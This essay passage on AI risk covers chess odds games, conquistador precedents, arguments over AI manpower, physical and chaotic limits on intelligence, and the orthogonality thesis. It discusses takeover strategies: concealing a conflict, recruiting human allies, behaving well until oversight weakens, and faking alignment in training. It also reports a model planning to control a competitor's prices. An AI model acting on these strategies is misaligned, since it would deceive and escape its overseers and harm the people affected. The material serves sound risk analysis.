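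Even Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 to Leela when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but the usual values of the pieces apply best to the end of the game. Leela Chess Zero's current estimates for the start are 3 points for a knight, only about 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, which fits the amateur's experience with the rook stuck in the corner.

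### The queen-for-knight challenge

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, although its opponents included many international masters. Even after Kaufman allowed an extra second per move, several grandmasters failed, and none of them came close to an even score.

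Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, lost more games than he won on his first day but eventually won the prize, 20 points to 14. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, and they often failed to win endgames when they were still a piece ahead.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, a chess forum discussion, Whittington (2026) objected that such fast games prove nothing because it is too easy to make silly mistakes in them. Kaufman agreed that Leela would be several hundred points weaker at long time limits. He added that people lost partly through tactical blunders and partly because Leela generally outplayed them, though at full queen odds there was usually a fairly obvious blunder. Another contributor pointed out that these engines can't win, or even draw, unless the human makes a mistake. A perfect player would always win with an extra queen, but in practice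 the engine makes it hard to play perfectly.

Most of the other data come from volunteers playing online, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives reasons to think they overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or take on a harder handicap, while those who are losing keep going. Players also copy Leela's speed and play worse than usual. A reader added that people resign more readily because the games don't count towards their rating and Leela always accepts a rematch. One person played more than a thousand games and produced a spike in the statistics. The post guesses that ratings estimated from these games were a couple of hundred points too high.

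The Jerusalem games avoid most of these problems, because the organisers paid for wins and draws, and most players used real boards and took their time. Selection could also make Leela look weaker than it is. The March challenge ended as soon as somebody won it, so Xiong's score is the best of many attempts, and he had played a lot of practice games. Another strong player needed about 70 games to reach an even score against Leela without its queen.

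### From the board to the world

An AI could hide its preparations, or even the fact that there was a contest, whereas chess players can see the whole board and know that they are playing. titotal imagines people discovering a hostile AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers, and says that intelligence would then be hard to use against a missile flying towards a server farm at 800 kilometres an hour. One reader replied that a superintelligence would keep the fight secret until it had already won.

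Hidden information can also help the people guarding an AI. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a passage noting that a guarded AI would know less about the countermeasures than human testers do. It would also have little practice at beating them, because a failed attempt could expose it, whereas Xiong could lose to Leela repeatedly and keep playing.

A queen has the same moves throughout a chess game, but in a war either side may invent a new weapon. This favours the more intelligent side, if it has the time and equipment to build what it designs. Speed could also favour an AI. A cyberattack that is over in minutes would leave people even less time to think than blitz chess does, but a struggle lasting years would give them time to find their mistakes.

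A chess player also has to move on their turn, with the pieces they have. An AI could behave well for years while people gave it more money, machinery and authority, and act against them only when its handicap was small. People could also wait, by delaying giving it these things while they learned from weaker systems.

A high chance of winning each contest may not be enough if a single loss would be disastrous. The amateur who beat Stockfish 90 per cent of the time with an extra queen would have only a 35 per cent chance of winning ten such games in a row.

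The most useful lesson from these games may be that exchanging pieces limits the stronger player's options. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The extra pieces let this player make exchanges until Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check that each one was harmless. Restricting an AI's access to computers and laboratories might work in a similar way, though people would have to know every route by which it could reach them.

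### Cortés and Pizarro

In war, unlike in chess, fighters often change sides, and a small force can gain most of its strength that way. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish conquests in the Americas show how little an invader may need at the start.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He fought some of the local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. After reaching the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor hostage, but the city rebelled and drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses on them. When Cortés returned to attack the city in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

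Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took the city. By then the two sides may have been roughly equal in number, so 500 men did not defeat millions on their own. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes such conquests as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each success brings more allies for the next battle. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their agreements with their allies.

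Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, after an epidemic and a civil war had weakened it. He got a meeting with the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed and captured him. Pizarro kept the emperor alive for months to issue orders on the Spaniards' behalf, then killed him and took the capital with the help of some of the Inca generals. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

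A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that European diseases, above all smallpox, decided both conquests. In Peru, an epidemic seems to have killed an emperor and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought the civil war. In Mexico, Cortés had already won battles, gained allies and seized the emperor before smallpox reached the capital, but that first attempt failed, and the successful one came after the epidemic. The reader also pointed out that people in most of Africa had more immunity to these diseases, and that Europeans did not conquer the region until the late nineteenth century.

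Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from 1506 onwards, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Epidemics played no part in his victories, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But Afonso was trying to hold only ports rather than whole empires. *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution partly to local allies but mainly to the Europeans' deference to powerful states outside Europe. On this account, small European forces often did well because they avoided fighting the strongest powers.

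We can learn little about intelligence itself from these cases. The Spaniards had the same kind of brains as the people they conquered, and their advantages included steel, horses, resistance to disease and experience of earlier conquests. Luck mattered too. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps a dozen other parties that wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar, and says that Cortés nearly lost his whole force several times.

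The conquests show that people can't judge how safe they are by comparing an opponent's initial resources with everything humanity owns, because their safety depends on how much of humanity would act together. If an AI offered one country an advantage over its rival, that country might side with the AI, as the Tlaxcalans sided with Cortés against the Aztecs. The people fighting on the AI's side might not think of it as the AI's war. Kokotajlo suggests that humans could fight other humans who have AI advisers, and that the advisers might end up controlling the winners.

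### Manpower and copies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI, in a chapter called "We'd Lose". Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks this outcome is far less obvious. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a 2023 essay in Understanding AI, he argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them.

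Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a powerful new weapon, but he couldn't build one himself. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The resulting project employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and in 1945 President Truman decided how to use the bombs. An AI that designed a new weapon would likewise need people to build it, and they might keep control of the weapon.

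The example also supports part of the opposing case. Szilard had no factory, but his idea helped persuade a government to build several. Cortés recruited allies, and he stayed in command because they disliked the Aztecs and one another too much to unite against him.

Lee doubted that an AI could recruit loyal helpers. It would have no friends or family, couldn't meet anyone in person, and would need people to keep its secrets for months or years. It would also depend on workers to repair power lines, cables and servers, so an AI that killed everyone with a virus would soon stop running. Robots couldn't yet do this work, and they needed people to repair them too. Lee therefore expected any takeover to be gradual and take decades, which would give people plenty of time to change course.

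If an AI needed human workers, that would not fully protect people, because the AI could keep them alive and still control what they did. A conqueror who depends on the population's labour usually has a reason to rule it, as the Spaniards did in Mexico.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky questions the assumption that there would be few AIs. He considers an AI that is no more intelligent than a person but can do any job that people do remotely from a computer. Developing this AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so its owner could use the same machines to run a huge number of copies.

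Karnofsky bases his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that such a system arrives around 2036. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the computing used for training would run a single copy for

10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. It would equally run some 300 million copies for one year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it.

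The number of copies depends directly on the two inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be only about 30 million. Even so, the estimate weakens the comparison between an AI and a clever chess player with few pieces, because numbers are a form of strength. An AI with this many copies could have millions of office workers and engineers, each no cleverer than the people they faced.

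AI copies with the abilities of office workers couldn't repair a power line themselves, and people could switch off the servers they run on. Karnofsky replies that the copies could hire or deceive human helpers, operate machinery remotely, and quietly acquire property and servers that were safe from shutdown. He asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks this should worry anyone. His claim that many copies could take physical control is the least certain part of his argument, because he gives no example of a group that has done so this way.

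He also expects people to supply much of the missing strength. Companies would use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons, because it was profitable. Like people planning a revolution, the AIs could mostly behave themselves until they had a good chance of winning. Lee agrees that a takeover would become more plausible as robots did more physical work. He recommends keeping power plants and pipelines off the internet and controlled by workers on site, and thinking carefully before automating more of the physical economy.

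Lee and Karnofsky differ most over whether the AIs would act together. Lee expects billions of systems with different goals, many of them helping people defend themselves. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power would offer little protection if the AIs shared an interest in defeating humans and could coordinate. Three hundred million copies would be a formidable opponent if they all worked against people, but if half of them worked for people, each side would have 150 million.

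## What intelligence cannot do

Three hundred million copies of an AI could not send a message from Earth to Mars in less than three minutes, because light takes that long even when the planet is at its closest. Anyone can predict this without knowing how intelligent the copies are or what their goals are. If there are enough limits like this, people could know that some dangerous plans will fail even if they can't foresee those plans.

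In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about how much good AI could do, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that extra intelligence stops helping when something else runs short, just as an air force with no planes left gains little by hiring more pilots. He names five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical law. Even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would face these limits, so he doubts that it could transform the world within days. He also rejects the opposite view, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

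The human constraints include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei assumes an AI that respects them, and notes that dropping this assumption brings the discussion back to risk. These constraints therefore slow a cure more than an attack, because a company selling a medicine has to show that it is safe for many kinds of patient and a poisoner doesn't. The other four limits apply to any agent. They rule out omnipotence but may still leave room for a catastrophe.

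### Physical law and the cost of computing

Amodei's examples of physical limits include the speed of light, the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and the fact that "pudding does not unstir". He regards such laws as absolute, but they allow abilities far beyond human ones. A signal needs at least a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, so an AI could act before anyone noticed. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people. The laws of physics also don't rule out a catastrophe, since they allow nuclear weapons and pandemics.

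Computation also requires a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a computer that erased just one bit for each key it tried would need some 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules to try them all. That is about three trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime.

No ordinary computer will ever find such a key by trying every value, however intelligent its designer. But trying every value is only one way to read the message. The attack on HAWK, for example, exploited a symmetry instead of searching harder. An attacker might also trick the owner into handing over the key, which takes hardly any computation.

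*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that extra computation soon brings little benefit, even when it is available. In an experiment on 100 chess positions, the chess engine Stockfish was just as likely to find the best move after examining about 8.4 million positions as after examining 128 times as many. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

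The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. Stockfish already plays far better than any human when it examines 8 million positions, so the returns diminished well above the human level. Searching more positions is also only one way to play better. The paper mentions that the program AlphaZero crushed Stockfish. It did so while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, because it evaluated each one better. Small advantages also add up. The paper estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

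### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) responds to this idea using chaos theory. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so someone who knows the present only approximately can't predict the distant future even approximately.

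If a forecast starts with a small error ε, the error after a time t is about

ε × e^(λt),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size a, which happens at t = ln(a/ε)/λ. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides ε by 1,000, and so extends the forecast by

ln(1000)/λ ≈ 6.9/λ.

The system's natural error-growth time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to become about 2.7 times as large. A thousandfold improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by about 6.9 of these periods, and a second thousandfold improvement adds only another 6.9.

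Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They strike it at slightly different points, where the directions of the surface differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle. By the time the balls have travelled 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least

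2Ld/R = 5d

apart. Each bounce thus multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. If one ball now hits the middle of a disk, the other misses the disk altogether.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | about 2 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | about 6 |
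| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom) | about 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | about 22 |

Heninger mistakenly says that quantum mechanics forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, and concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But the correction hardly affects his argument, since the extra precision would make only ten more bounces predictable.

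Weather is harder to predict than pinball in one respect: errors grow faster in small movements of air than in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If each extended it by half as much as the last, an endless series of improvements would extend it by only twice as much as the first. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed simulations become useless after about 10 days, while *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data.

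Forecasters can still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems. They know that July in London will be warmer than January, for example, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

Some stories about superintelligence depend on impossible forecasts. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because the chain would pass through something chaotic long before it ended.

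Chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second, so a simulated copy of someone's brain might soon stop matching the original. If so, an AI could not rehearse a long conversation on the copy and rely on the real person to give the same answers. But human fraudsters already deceive people without such a copy. Someone who sends the same email to a million people needs only a few replies and doesn't have to predict who will send them.

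### Steering without forecasting

Good pinball players keep the ball in play for far more than 12 bounces. According to Heninger, professionals catch it on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. They avoid the disks, where nobody can predict its path. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill, but it also shows that being unable to predict the ball's path there does not necessarily limit the score. Someone might also get a high score without playing well, by opening the machine and changing the number.

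An agent can also control a chaotic system by correcting it repeatedly. If a player could nudge the ball before each bounce, and could measure and set its path to within a micrometre, each bounce would increase the error to roughly five micrometres and the next nudge would bring it back to one. The player could keep the ball bouncing between the disks a thousand times this way. A player with equally good instruments who could only launch the ball would lose track of it after about six bounces.

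*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its swings are chaotic, but vibrating it very fast can hold it upright without any forecast of how it would otherwise have moved.

An agent that can't do either of these things can choose a plan that doesn't depend on the unpredictable part. For example, an army that doesn't know next month's weather can pack for both rain and snow. The same post argues that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet people face the same chaos and still make plans that work. The argument would be reassuring only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. According to the post, there is no reason to assume this. The 2026 discoveries in mathematics and cryptography are evidence against it in those two fields.

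Steering a chaotic system requires continual contact with it, so an AI that loses its connection soon loses control, and people might exploit this weakness. Guards can also make their inspections unpredictable by choosing the times with dice. An AI could not work out the schedule in advance, however intelligent it was, but it could respond by behaving well all the time.

### Missing data

A burglar who knows nothing about a four-digit code has to try 5,000 combinations on average. A genius would need as many, because every combination is equally likely. But if four buttons are worn and the code uses each of them once, only 24 combinations remain. An intelligent burglar may notice wear that others miss, but a new keypad has no wear to notice.

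Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses the need for data to argue against an intelligence explosion. It starts from Bostrom's proposal that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement. If the system contributes more effort as it becomes more intelligent, growth is exponential when the resistance stays constant, but only linear when the resistance rises in step with intelligence. Benthall then examines how hard it would be for a system to improve its predictions by rewriting itself.

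He models prediction with Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H)/P(D),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. P(H) is the prior, the probability the system gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how probable they are overall. A system could improve its predictions in four ways:

- It could calculate the rule more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
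- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is whatever it believes before learning anything.
- It could get better data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that self-modification alone can't improve prediction much, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data. He admits the argument is not decisive.

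It shows that a limit exists but not how high it is. A system that drew every correct conclusion from the data already on the internet might predict far better than any person. The prior is also less fixed in practice than in the model, since a system that designs a successor can use everything it has learned to choose the successor's starting assumptions. A dangerous AI could also go beyond self-modification by buying faster hardware and collecting data, as AI companies already do.

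Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) uses research on human experts to estimate the limits of intelligence. Expertise depends on feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they learn quickly whether they were right, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists get poorer feedback and benefit much less from experience. Some domains may be unpredictable for anyone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

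Tetlock's later forecasting tournament had more hopeful results. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.5, the best forecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year and the others 0.37. The best were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. If chaos had been the main obstacle, forecasting three times as far ahead would have required enormously better measurements, which the best forecasters did not have. Most forecasters were therefore much less accurate than they could have been, at least for events less than a year away.

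Sotala thinks an AI could forecast better than people can. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they typically keep track of about three causes and six steps, while computer models already handle thousands of variables. He also doubts that intelligence has a natural ceiling just above the human level, because human brains are limited by things unrelated to the value of intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal. But these arguments don't establish how much better an AI's political forecasts would be.

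He also thinks that an AI could get much of its feedback from existing records. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up, and an AI could similarly test its predictions about people against videos and online discussions. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* objects that for most tasks the data needed for practice do not exist. It argues that simulations can't supply them, partly because a system can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand.

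Both can be right about different tasks. An AI could practise on a great deal of published software and recorded argument, but it would have no archive of successful takeovers to practise on. Sotala names software security as a field that an AI could master mostly without outside interaction. Skill in breaking into computers would be useful for many other plans.

Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan for conquering the world that covered every contingency. But it might not need one, just as a chess master wins without working out the whole game at the first move. The abstract of his first draft said that an AI might plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks, but he left this claim out of the revised abstract.

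### Waiting for experiments and construction

Cells divide at their own pace, and a mouse takes weeks to grow up however fast the experimenter thinks. Amodei notes that scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each depends on the result of the last, so a project such as curing cancer may take a minimum amount of time, however intelligent the researcher.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (If Anyone Builds It) accepts that waiting would become the bottleneck. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast.

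The article then lists ways to shorten the hour in the shop. An AI might run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test. It might build a device that works whichever of ten theories is true, and so skip the test. Or it might realise that earlier observations already contain the answer. The article's evidence includes the Human Genome Project, whose researchers kept improving their methods and mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years. The project finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

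The article's other example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. During an eclipse in 1919, astronomers confirmed its prediction about the bending of starlight. But the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that they had known about for decades, so a careful reasoner could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse. Einstein's work also shows that reasoning without experiments can produce errors as well as correct them. In 1911 he predicted only half the correct amount of bending, and he corrected the figure in 1915 by improving his theory, before anyone had managed to measure the bending.

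Some delays come from a shortage of ideas. Amodei points out that scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He also expects intelligence to find ways around many limits in the long run, for instance by replacing animal experiments with faster ones on cells. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong post, goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable.

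Construction takes time as well. People need years to build a chip factory, and an AI that depended on human builders would have to wait. Physics allows faster manufacturing, since some bacteria build complete copies of themselves in 20 minutes. But an AI would need equipment and experiments to develop anything comparable, and the first version would probably fail.

These delays could help people, because inspectors can look for the deliveries, electricity and staff that laboratories and factories need. The delays offer much less protection against an attack that uses existing computers and weapons.

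## Whether greater capability determines what a system wants

An agent subject to all of these limits could still be able to cure a disease or spread one, and its goals would determine which it did. People often assume that great intelligence would determine those goals too, either because a brilliant machine would be wise enough to be kind or because it would want to rule.

A chess program gives a simple reason to doubt that greater capability determines what a system wants. The program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program's goal changes from winning to losing, but it still searches as far ahead as before.

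### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this idea into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis. He treats intelligence and final goals as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes on a graph, so either can vary without the other changing. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

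Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This skill is as useful to someone who wants to count grains of sand as it is to a doctor. He allows a few exceptions to the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

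Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General purpose intelligence*, thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, since no agent could function if it needed twenty years to look up its goal. He argues that a highly intelligent agent could exist with more or less any other goal.

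Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects this view must believe that, for some goal, no designer could ever build an efficient agent that pursued it, even with unlimited time and intelligence. They must also believe that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to build the agent would fail, and that no possible course of training or evolution could produce one. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

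AIXI, one of his supporting examples, is weaker than it looks. It is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that collects rewards as well as possible, whatever the rewards are for. But an agent rewarded for counting sand may find a way to trigger the rewards without counting any. AIXI therefore shows that good planning works with any reward, which is not quite the same as showing that it works with any goal in the outside world.

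Armstrong also argues that human goals vary widely, and that an AI modelled closely on a person could have any goal that person had, however strange. Scientists, who are stereotypically intelligent, have differed greatly in character. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski sent bombs through the post. These examples are hand-picked. They are enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness in humans, but they are weak evidence about minds far more intelligent than humans.

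### From possible goals to probable ones

A highly intelligent AI whose goal is to count grains of sand may be possible even if no one is ever likely to build one. Similarly, a deck of cards can be in any order, but a new deck comes sorted by suit. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility. It doesn't imply that designers would find it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects people.

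Even if most possible goals leave no room for human welfare, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would probably have a harmful one, because nobody builds AI by picking a goal at random. Armstrong expects the first advanced systems to come from particular teams aiming for a small range of goals. For those teams, he thinks the relevance of the orthogonality thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence alone will not supply good goals. He adds that programmers often get exactly the goal they specified and realise only later that they wanted something else.

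The thesis also doesn't imply that a system keeps its goals as it becomes more capable. An alchemist who wants above all to turn lead into gold with a chemical recipe will have to change that goal after learning enough physics, because no such recipe exists. Greater understanding can therefore change an agent's goals, but the new goals won't necessarily be kinder than the old ones.

The most important claim for the next few years is that present training methods produce capable systems with goals their developers didn't intend. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counted sand than one with human-like values. This was reasonable when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. Today's language models start by learning to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, and a developer would have to work quite hard to turn one into a system whose only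 goal was counting sand.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace thinks trained systems may end up with values close to human ones. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, since leaving out a single component such as boredom could produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs of faces almost never do. She also points out that people's values differ, so an AI's values need not match anyone's exactly. Nobody knows how close they would have to be.

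The comparison with faces leaves out the difference between knowing what people value and pursuing it. A fraudster may understand a victim's hopes very well without wanting to fulfil them. A system that generates faces only has to know what faces look like, whereas a safe AI has to act on its knowledge of human values. Grace accepts one version of this worry, which is that a system might understand that it is in training and behave as its developers wish until they release it. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

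### The drive to dominate

If intelligence doesn't bring kindness, there is no reason to think it brings ambition. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that the main mistake in the debate about AI risk was to equate intelligence with dominance. Some people want to dominate others, he said, because evolution made humans a social species with a hierarchy. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives, but he said orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, do not. The smartest people aren't usually in charge, and political leaders often have staff who are more intelligent than they are and have no wish to replace them. LeCun expected engineers to design AI to be like these staff.

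The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He describes intelligence as the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal, and says that the goals come from somewhere else. Intelligence and a taste for conquest go together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Pinker sees no reason for them to go together in a machine that somebody designed. His view is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom treats as a reason to worry about AI, but Pinker offers it as reassurance.

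LeCun and Pinker give good reason to doubt that a machine will want power simply because it is intelligent. But an AI could cause harm without wanting power, just as people harm orangutans by clearing their forests to grow palm oil, with no desire to dominate them. An AI could also seek power without valuing it for its own sake, if instrumental convergence is true and agents with very different goals find many of the same means useful.

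Competitive processes are not unique to biology. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so if beating rivals scores well, a system may learn to beat rivals. Language models have also learned from the writing of humans, who do have a drive to dominate. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had several models run competing vending machines. NeuronFeed reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. Fable 5 behaved like a ruthless business owner, whether or not it "wanted" to dominate.

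The comparison with loyal staff assumes that engineers know how to produce loyalty. Human staff share most of their employers' basic interests, and an employer can dismiss them. Developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, acknowledges in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

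An agent can understand why it was given a goal without caring about the reason. People know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, and they still use contraception. Pinker also argues that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. It probably would, but understanding what they meant wouldn't by itself make the machine care about it.

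### Would a rational machine discover morality?

Some philosophers think that a mind which reasoned well enough would become good. Their argument needs several steps:

1. Some acts are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which ones.
3. Anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has a motive not to do it.
4. This motive would outweigh the agent's other goals.

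Philosophers have disagreed about the first step for centuries, and no experiment can settle it, so Armstrong leaves it aside. He asks which goals engineers could put into a machine, and notes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to go off because people will die. The question is whether a much smarter missile would behave differently.

The second step assumes that intelligence helps a system discover what is moral. But expertise depends on feedback, and no lost game or failed forecast shows that a moral theory is wrong. A superintelligence might still make progress by finding contradictions in bad theories, but that wouldn't rule out monstrous theories that are consistent.

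The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from reason, without relying on moral observation. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he starts from the fact that every agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything. He argues that an agent must therefore claim a right to them, and that because it claims this right only because it is an agent, it must grant the same right to every other agent. Armstrong cites a 2013 proposal by the computer scientist András Kornai to use this argument as a starting point for AI morality.

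The weak point is the move from needing something to having a right to it. A burglar needs darkness, but doesn't have to believe that the neighbours are obliged to turn off their lights. An AI could need electricity and computers to reach its goal, and do what it could to keep them, without claiming a right to them. It could then refuse to grant others such a right without being inconsistent.

David Hume rejected the third step. He held that belief alone can't make anyone act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them. Bostrom draws on Hume but tries not to rely on his theory. He suggests that even if moral truths do move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

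He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man will choose agony on a future Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational. But the man could be brilliant at arranging his life around this preference, and somebody trying to predict his behaviour would need to know what the preference was, not whether it was rational.

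A critic can object that Bostrom's definition reserves the word "intelligence" for planning, which makes his conclusion true by definition. It is also a little strange to imagine a mind that understands everything except ethics. If moral truths exist and anyone who understands them is moved to act on them, some combinations of very high intelligence and terrible goals might be impossible. But Bostrom's definition at least identifies the ability that makes an agent dangerous, since a brilliant planner with no moral sense would be just as dangerous if philosophers declined to call it intelligent.

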